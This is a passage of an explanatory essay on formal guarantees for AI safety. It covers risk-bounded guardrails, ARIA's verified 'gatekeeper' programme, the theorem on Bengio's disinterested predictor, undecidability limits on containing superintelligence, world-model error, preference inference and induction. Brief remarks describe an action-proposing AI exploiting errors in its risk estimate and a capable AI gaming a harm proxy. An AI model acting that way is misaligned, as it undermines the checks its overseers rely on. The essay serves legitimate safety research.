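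Even a guardrail given the true hidden string allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with up to a 10% risk of explosion. This is because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The experiment had only 1,024 theories, and the true one was always among them. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved difficulties, such as estimating the weights and finding the most cautious plausible theory fast enough. The AI that proposes actions might also learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

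### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The strongest evidence that such proofs can work outside a simulation comes from HACMS, an older programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Ammann (2026) reports in *Safeguarded AI* that components such as the verified operating-system kernel seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. These proofs are about software, which is much easier to model than a city or a human body.

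Ammann directs a programme on AI and mathematical proof at ARIA, a British research agency. The programme first planned to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". It has since moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building tools for models, specifications and proofs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is starting with cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration.

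Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested a guardrail that replaces dangerous actions with safer ones. They point out that refusing to act can itself be dangerous, for example when a car is heading for an obstacle. They start from a "safety value" used in control theory, which measures how close the system will come to failure if it does everything it can to avoid failing. For the robot in the corridor, this is the distance to the edge minus the stopping distance. When the robot is 1.3 metres from the edge, the value is +0.3 metres on the dry floor and −0.03 metres on the wet one, where a fall is already unavoidable.

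Pandya and colleagues trained a language model with about a billion parameters to estimate this value from text descriptions. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, it predicted danger more accurately than guardrails trained on labelled text, and the agents still did their tasks well. But the learned value is an approximation, so the exact method's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

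Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address the danger that the system which estimates harm is itself untrustworthy. They propose training it only to predict, and never rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. Their main theorem compares the trained predictor with randomly initialised ones that have a similar training loss:

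probability that training gives a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. As an invented example, if R were one in a trillion and C were a million, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training favours such errors.

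The whole argument depends on C and R, since the inequality is simple algebra. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The theorem also measures harm by the ideal Bayesian predictions from the available data. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a predictor can match those predictions perfectly and still miss it.

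### What undecidability rules out

Some writers argue that proofs of safety are impossible in principle. Suppose a program called Check could correctly determine whether any program will ever cause harm. For any program Q, we could build a new program that simulates Q harmlessly and does something harmful if Q ever finishes. Running Check on the new program would then reveal whether Q finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine that for every Q. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none have.

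Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating everything it might do, which they show is infeasible. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, conclude from such results that 100% guarantees of security are unattainable.

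The theorems apply only to a checker that must give the right answer for every program. A verifier can instead approve only programs for which it has a safety proof. It will reject some safe programs, but it will never approve one that violates the specification in the model. For example, the program "move forward one metre and stop" is easy to prove safe in an empty corridor, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. Developers can also design a program so that a proof is possible, as the seL4 team did.

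The robot example shows that the AI itself doesn't need to be checkable. Its neural network could run any program, even one that nobody can tell will ever finish, and the proof would still hold because the braking controller can override the network. Containment is harder when the AI's outputs are long computer programs or advice to politicians. A gatekeeper could still reject whatever it can't prove safe, but it might have to reject nearly everything useful.

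Brcic and Yampolskiy also cite Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness. People therefore need some other reason to trust the proof checker. This is a small problem in practice, because a checker can be a few hundred lines of code that many people have read.

### When the world model is false

The wet-floor objection is more serious than the one from Rice's theorem. Similar failures have happened in practice, when attackers broke into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs covered the software and assumed the hardware would behave as described.

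Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a controller proven safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 10,000 steps, this lower bound is 99% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in 10,000. The calculation is sound, but relying on it requires a justification for the value of ε.

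Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people, who are too complex to predict, with a set of possible behaviours instead of probabilities. The model might allow a porter to walk anywhere at up to 2 metres per second, and the verifier would have to check every movement this permits. But if the model also allows the porter to push the robot, no controller is safe near the stairs. Someone must decide which behaviours to leave out of the model, and the guarantee does not cover those behaviours.

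They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI can cause harm using a model that is accurate along one path to success, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every path. The AI's model may also be encoded in a neural network in a form nobody can inspect.

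Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can ask why the designers assumed a braking strength of 2, which is harder when the assumption is implicit in test results. They also recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a backup controller ready. A robot that measured its braking at every ordinary stop would notice a wet corridor, but not a single wet patch just before the stairs.

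Adequate models of complex systems mostly do not exist yet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority and describes them as challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) gives a more optimistic view, citing evidence that agents can learn simplified models whose error can be measured.

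### When people can't say what they want

Unlike "don't fall down the stairs", "don't harm anyone" is hard to specify, because people disagree about borderline cases and whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on almost anything. Designers can use a simpler measure that usually goes along with harm, but a capable AI may find ways to score well on it and still cause harm.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that observing what people do isn't enough to learn what they want. It treats a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns wants into actions. We can observe only the behaviour. If a porter always takes the ramp although the lift is faster, the porter may dislike lifts, or may want to be fast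 and wrongly think the lift is slower. A planner that always picks the best action for R also behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst action for −R.

More data can't separate these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either. Changing "best" to "worst" and adding a minus sign takes only a few bits, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some absurd explanations are about as simple as the simplest one. An observer therefore needs assumptions about how people's actions relate to their wishes, and can't get them from behaviour alone.

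Dalrymple and colleagues accept that learning preferences from behaviour has serious difficulties, but argue that a specification doesn't have to include everything people value. It can be sufficient for safety without being necessary, or cover only a few hazards, such as a DNA synthesiser making certain pathogens. Designers can also require the system to satisfy several candidate specifications at once. AI could help by proposing and criticising specifications, and by finding cases where two conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do.

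This works well for narrow hazards, because we can keep a robot off the stairs without understanding the porter's wishes. It works much less well for a general-purpose AI, which could cause harm in ways that no list of hazards includes. Bengio and colleagues (2026) leave the choice of harmful event to people, and remark that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

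### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, one of the strongest objections to this approach was that formal proofs of software took a lot of highly specialised labour. Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. AI has greatly weakened this objection. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), recounts that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of the famous P ≠ NP question about the limits of efficient computation, had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean. ARIA had already dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for the programme because Dalrymple expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway.

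Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because the checker rejects any proof with a mistake in it. ARIA suggests that proof checking could also improve AI training. A program can pass a set of tests by exploiting gaps in them, but a proof has to cover every case.

But VP ≠ VNP is a mathematical statement that no fact about the physical world could make false. The braking proof depends on an assumption about how slippery the floor is, and using AI to write the proof faster doesn't make that assumption more likely to be true. AI can help people measure floors and draft specifications, but a proof checker can't verify that the measurements are right or that the specification matches what people intended. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

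## Whether the assumptions can be justified or checked

The braking proof depends on how slippery the floor is, which can be measured. Other assumptions behind guarantees for agents are harder to support, such as that every mistake is reversible, that similar situations call for similar precautions, or that a computable rule produces the data. Philosophers disagree about whether such assumptions need a common foundation, and only some of them can be tested with data.

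### One principle or many local ones

Hume's single principle that nature is uniform is hard to state precisely, because nature is uniform in some respects and not in others. Goodman's puzzle about predictions that switch tomorrow adds to the difficulty, because any record of the past fits many patterns that differ in the future.

Sober argues that Hume made a logical mistake, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a "quantifier-shift fallacy". Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that we all have the same mother. Samir Okasha and John Norton also deny that induction follows universal rules. Okasha accepts Bayes' rule, but he points out that people can't use it to work out what to believe from the data alone, because the result also depends on what they believed before.

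On this local view, two inferences of the same form can differ in quality. If one battery lasts eight hours, the delivery robot can expect the next battery of that model to last about as long, because the factory makes them alike. But if one office worker orders parcels on Tuesdays, the robot learns little about when the worker next door orders them.

But this assumption also needs support. The factory's past quality checks provide some if they still work, which is another assumption. Sober acknowledges this problem. The local view avoids Hume's circle only by starting a regress, in which each assumption rests on another inference with its own assumptions.

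Okasha replies that a regress of justifications is less troubling than a circular one. On Hume's picture, all inductive reasoning depends on "an enormous, untestable assumption about the way the world is", whereas on the local picture a critic can only keep asking for the next justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this resolves the problem, but they agree that the local picture is closer to how researchers defend their conclusions.

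Okasha's reply works best for people who already know a lot, such as engineers modelling brakes, and is less helpful for a learner that starts with almost no background knowledge. The philosopher Marc Lange argues from the history of science that scientists have sometimes made inductions with very little theory to guide them. AIXI is an extreme case because its designers give it no facts about its surroundings. Its prior therefore has to serve as a general assumption about the world.

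Sterkenburg notes that even the computability of nature is an assumption. We can only use computable prediction methods, but nature might not be computable. Schurz appeals to the track record of science, which supports following science for now but doesn't show which untried actions are safe.

### Simplicity as a general assumption

The leading candidate for a general assumption is that the world is simple, meaning that short programs can describe its regularities. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this assumption is very modest because it requires the environment to have some structure but doesn't specify what kind.

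In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter asked how much this assumption helps a learner that labels cases as 0 or 1. They first replaced Wolpert's equal weights with a universal prior and proved that some learner has an expected error below 1/2. If every label so far was 1, their learner predicts 1 for the remaining cases. The rule "always 1" is so simple that it keeps a fixed share of the prior however many cases there are, while rules that fit the data but later give a 0 have a vanishing share. The learner may gain nothing under any other rule, so its advantage can be tiny, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

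Their second result is stronger. It is about a learner that chooses the simplest labelling consistent with its training data. Suppose there are n cases, the learner sees the labels of a small random share θ of them, and the true labelling has complexity K. The learner's error on the other cases is then at most roughly

2K / (θn).

With a million cases, 50,000 labelled examples and a rule of 500 bits, the bound is 2% before constants, which add up to about 2 percentage points more. If the labels have no pattern, K, the length of the rule in bits, is about a million and the bound is useless.

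The theorem requires broad training data. In an example from the paper, the cases are the 16 strings of four binary digits, and the label is the first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably conclude that the label is always 0, and then get the other eight wrong. This is a serious limitation for agents, because their own actions determine which data they get. A robot that never leaves the ground floor will probably be wrong about the other floors, however simple the building is. The learner in the theorem is also uncomputable.

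### Evidence that real data are simple

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data look like the patternless data that are typical under equal weights. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and the speech recordings in LibriSpeech to 8.36 GB, including the decompression program. If all files of the original size were equally likely, the chance of compressing the reviews this much would be less than 1 in 10^(1.29 billion). Wasteful file formats can also make data compressible, so they shuffled the data and compressed them again. The shuffled data compressed to 836.7 MB and 9.69 GB, so much of the saving on the reviews, and some of it on the speech, came from the order of the data.

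They also used trained networks to compress labels. A network that gives the correct labels high probability can encode them briefly. For most of the tables they tried and for two standard sets of images, the code was short even after adding the length of the network's description. In another test, they turned tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel per feature, and trained a small vision network on them. The network predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and a bound based on its compressed size accounted for most of its accuracy.

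Language models also give higher probability to simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured each sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the sequence's complexity. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced repetitive sequences far more often than would be expected by chance.

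These experiments don't show whether a preference for simplicity causes good predictions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* by varying the strength of the preference. Their networks learned functions that take seven binary digits and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. The researchers trained each network on 64 inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance.

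The researchers first drew 100 million sets of random weights and recorded which functions the untrained networks computed. With small initial weights, the probability of a given function of complexity K was roughly proportional to 2^(−K), as in the universal prior. The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to start at any level of complexity. With larger initial weights, the preference for simple functions was weaker, and the trained networks made far more errors on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

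Even the weaker preference gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this did not make up for the huge number of complex ones. For example, if a function's probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), where K is its complexity, all the functions of complexity 100 together would be about 34 million times as likely as all those of complexity 50.

The researchers saw the same pattern in networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. They could not calculate the full theory for networks of that size. They also expect training to add other useful biases in large models such as GPT-4.

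Together, these studies are good evidence that the data people collect are strongly patterned and that a bias towards simplicity helps networks learn from such data. They are weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because people tend to collect data in which they expect to find patterns. A compressed file of 393 MB is also much larger than a short program. All the data come from the past, so Hume's question about the future remains unanswered.

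Agents face the further problem that traps can be simple. "The left door leads to hell" takes about as many bits to describe as "the right door leads to hell", so the robot can't use a preference for simplicity to decide which door to take.

### The search for a natural reference machine

Whether something counts as simple also depends on the reference machine. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, considers a machine rigged to print a certain string of a million random bits if its input is 0. On any other input, it skips the first bit and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. The string's probability is at least 1/2 on the rigged machine and about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary one. Both machines are universal, so the mathematical definition gives no reason to prefer one.

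Müller proposed that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. He therefore studied a random walk that stays among universal machines. Once a machine has read the first bit of its input, it acts on the remaining bits as some machine, possibly a different one. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit and the walk moves to the machine it then acts as. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning weights that another step leaves unchanged, those weights would measure how natural each machine is.

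He proved that no such distribution exists. Some machines, like computer viruses, mostly imitate slightly altered copies of themselves, and the walk can move along a chain of these copies forever. For example, if its chance of leaving the chain were 1/4 at the first copy, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it would have a 58% chance of never leaving.

A second proof shows that the walk can't give weights to the set of all machines. For any computable way of renaming strings, a new machine can run the old one and rename its output. The walk has the same structure after the renaming, so the old and new machines would need equal weights. Each machine has infinitely many renamed versions, and infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to 1. Müller found weights for some restricted sets of machines, but renaming a whole set gives another that is equally good. He concludes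 that every other attempt will leave at least this ambiguity. His argument resembles Goodman's puzzle because in both, what counts as a simple pattern depends on the choice of names.

Other proposals don't remove the ambiguity:

- Requiring a short interpreter to and from some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard machine, as Leike and Hutter point out.
- *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over all universal machines. This gives the same class of priors as before, because someone still has to weight the machines.
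- *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) distinguishes a stricter definition, on which a universal machine must be able to imitate any other after reading a fixed prefix. Müller's rigged machine meets this definition if the ordinary one does.

Ebtekar and colleagues instead treat the machine as a convention, or "Schelling point", a choice people can settle on because they expect others to do the same. People can then write programs in whatever language they like and count its interpreter as part of what they already know. This is a sensible way to keep the constants in prediction bounds small. But agreeing on a machine doesn't make the world simple relative to it or make an agent's prior safe.

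### Which assumptions data can test

| Assumption | What data can reveal |
|---|---|
| Inputs in use resemble those in training | a large shift, from the inputs alone |
| The same rule still gives the right labels | a change, but only from new labels |
| Some rule in the hypothesis class is accurate | a failure, through high training errors |
| Similar situations call for similar precautions | counterexamples among the cases tried |
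| The environment is computable | nothing, since some program can print any finite record |
| There are no traps | traps that someone has already entered |

A shift in the inputs is the easiest failure to detect. Suppose 1% of the floor patches in training were glass staircases, and the robot looks at 100 random patches in a new building. If nothing has changed, the chance of seeing ten or more glass staircases is less than one in ten million, so seeing ten would be strong evidence of a shift. The robot could detect this before driving anywhere. But if someone has polished the floor and it looks the same, comparing images won't help, and the robot needs new information about which patches are slippery.

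In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, Fauriat (2026) points out that a possibility missing from a model doesn't widen the model's error bars, because it isn't in the calculation. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a bird that expects to be fed every morning and is most confident on the day the farmer kills it. He concludes that nobody can check a model's basic assumptions from inside the model. This conclusion is too pessimistic about shifts that change the inputs, as the count of staircases shows, but it fits traps well.

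To see why, take a building without traps and another that is identical except that the freight lift destroys any robot that enters it. If the robot has never entered the lift, both buildings give its history h the same probability. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of a trap = old odds × P(h | trap) / P(h | no trap) = old odds × 1.

Trips elsewhere therefore never change the robot's opinion of the lift, which is also why a dogmatic prior can last forever.

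Evidence about other actions can help an agent judge an untried one if something connects them. Suppose the robot assumes that the freight lift and the passenger lift come from the same maker, and that any fault would affect both and cause an accident once in 1,000 rides. If it starts with a 10% probability of a fault, 5,000 safe rides in the passenger lift reduce that to about 0.07%. But these rides are evidence about the freight lift only because of the assumed connection, and that assumption needs its own support. The local view describes this situation well, including the regress of assumptions that each need support.

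### Learning about traps in stages

Kosoy has suggested replacing the assumption that there are no traps with a weaker one, that weaker learners can safely gather the knowledge that stronger learners need. She imagines a sequence of learners A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each more powerful than the one before, and proposes two conditions:

1. A₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step, and runs for T₀ steps, where ε₀T₀ is much less than 1.
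2. A₁ starts with everything A₀ observed and then falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₁. The same holds for each later learner.

For example, a slow cart with soft bumpers might map a building before a fast robot uses it. If the cart has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per trip and makes 10,000 trips, its total risk is about 1%. The risk must also shrink from stage to stage, since 100 stages with a 1% risk each leave a 37% chance of avoiding disaster.

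Kosoy's main example is the sequence from evolution to human civilisation to individual people. In billions of years, evolution has not produced an organism that destroyed all life, and people start with much of the knowledge built up through evolution and by earlier generations. She also notes that early experimenters with electricity knew too little physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world. She thinks some optimism of this kind is probably part of being rational.

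A critic replied that most species have gone extinct, and that nobody can learn to avoid nuclear war by trial and error. Kosoy answered that her condition is meant to cover such cases, because people already know enough from earlier stages to see that nuclear war is a bad idea. The critic accepted the research direction, but expected that the real world does not satisfy the condition and objected to treating algorithms that depend on it as safe. A selection effect also weakens the evidence from evolution, because if some organism had destroyed all life, nobody would be here to observe it.

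Kosoy notes that the condition may require little more than that the environments be learnable, since the first learner could be any algorithm that already succeeds in them. The condition would be more substantial if the first learner had to be computationally simple. She also notes that what counts as a trap depends on how one divides the possibilities into hypotheses. If one of two buttons leads to hell under one hypothesis and the other does under a second, the agent faces a trap. If a single hypothesis has a hidden coin toss decide which button leads to hell, no policy can do better than even odds, so the agent has no regret.

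The condition is most convincing when there is a specific reason to expect it to hold. Three possible reasons came up in the discussion: physical laws are the same everywhere, most effects of a local action fade with distance and time, and small systems often behave like large ones, so a city can serve as a model for a country. People can study these regularities without entering a trap, but none of them rules out a hazard that appears only when an agent becomes more capable.

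### Findings that would matter

Supporters of simplicity as a general assumption should want more experiments like those of Mingard and colleagues, on problems from medicine, economics and other fields that nobody chose for their regularity. If networks with a weaker preference for simplicity did equally well there, the case for a general assumption would be weaker. If a single learner with a fixed prior did well from small samples in many unrelated fields, the local view would be harder to defend. Goldblum and colleagues already see the use of one type of network, the transformer, for language, images and tables as a step toward such a learner. Defenders of the local view can reply that these networks usually need a lot of data from each field.

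Someone could revive the case for a universal agent by proving that a well-motivated restriction on reference machines rules out dogmatic priors. Müller's renaming argument suggests that such a restriction would have to depend on what the strings describe, not only on how machines emulate each other.

For traps, the most useful evidence would come from accident records. Investigators could check how often a smaller, recoverable incident with the same cause came before an irreversible one, and whether a weaker system could have found the danger. If both were nearly always true, Kosoy's condition would be more plausible. A serious harm with no earlier warning in weaker systems would strengthen the case for using a mentor or a pessimistic agent.
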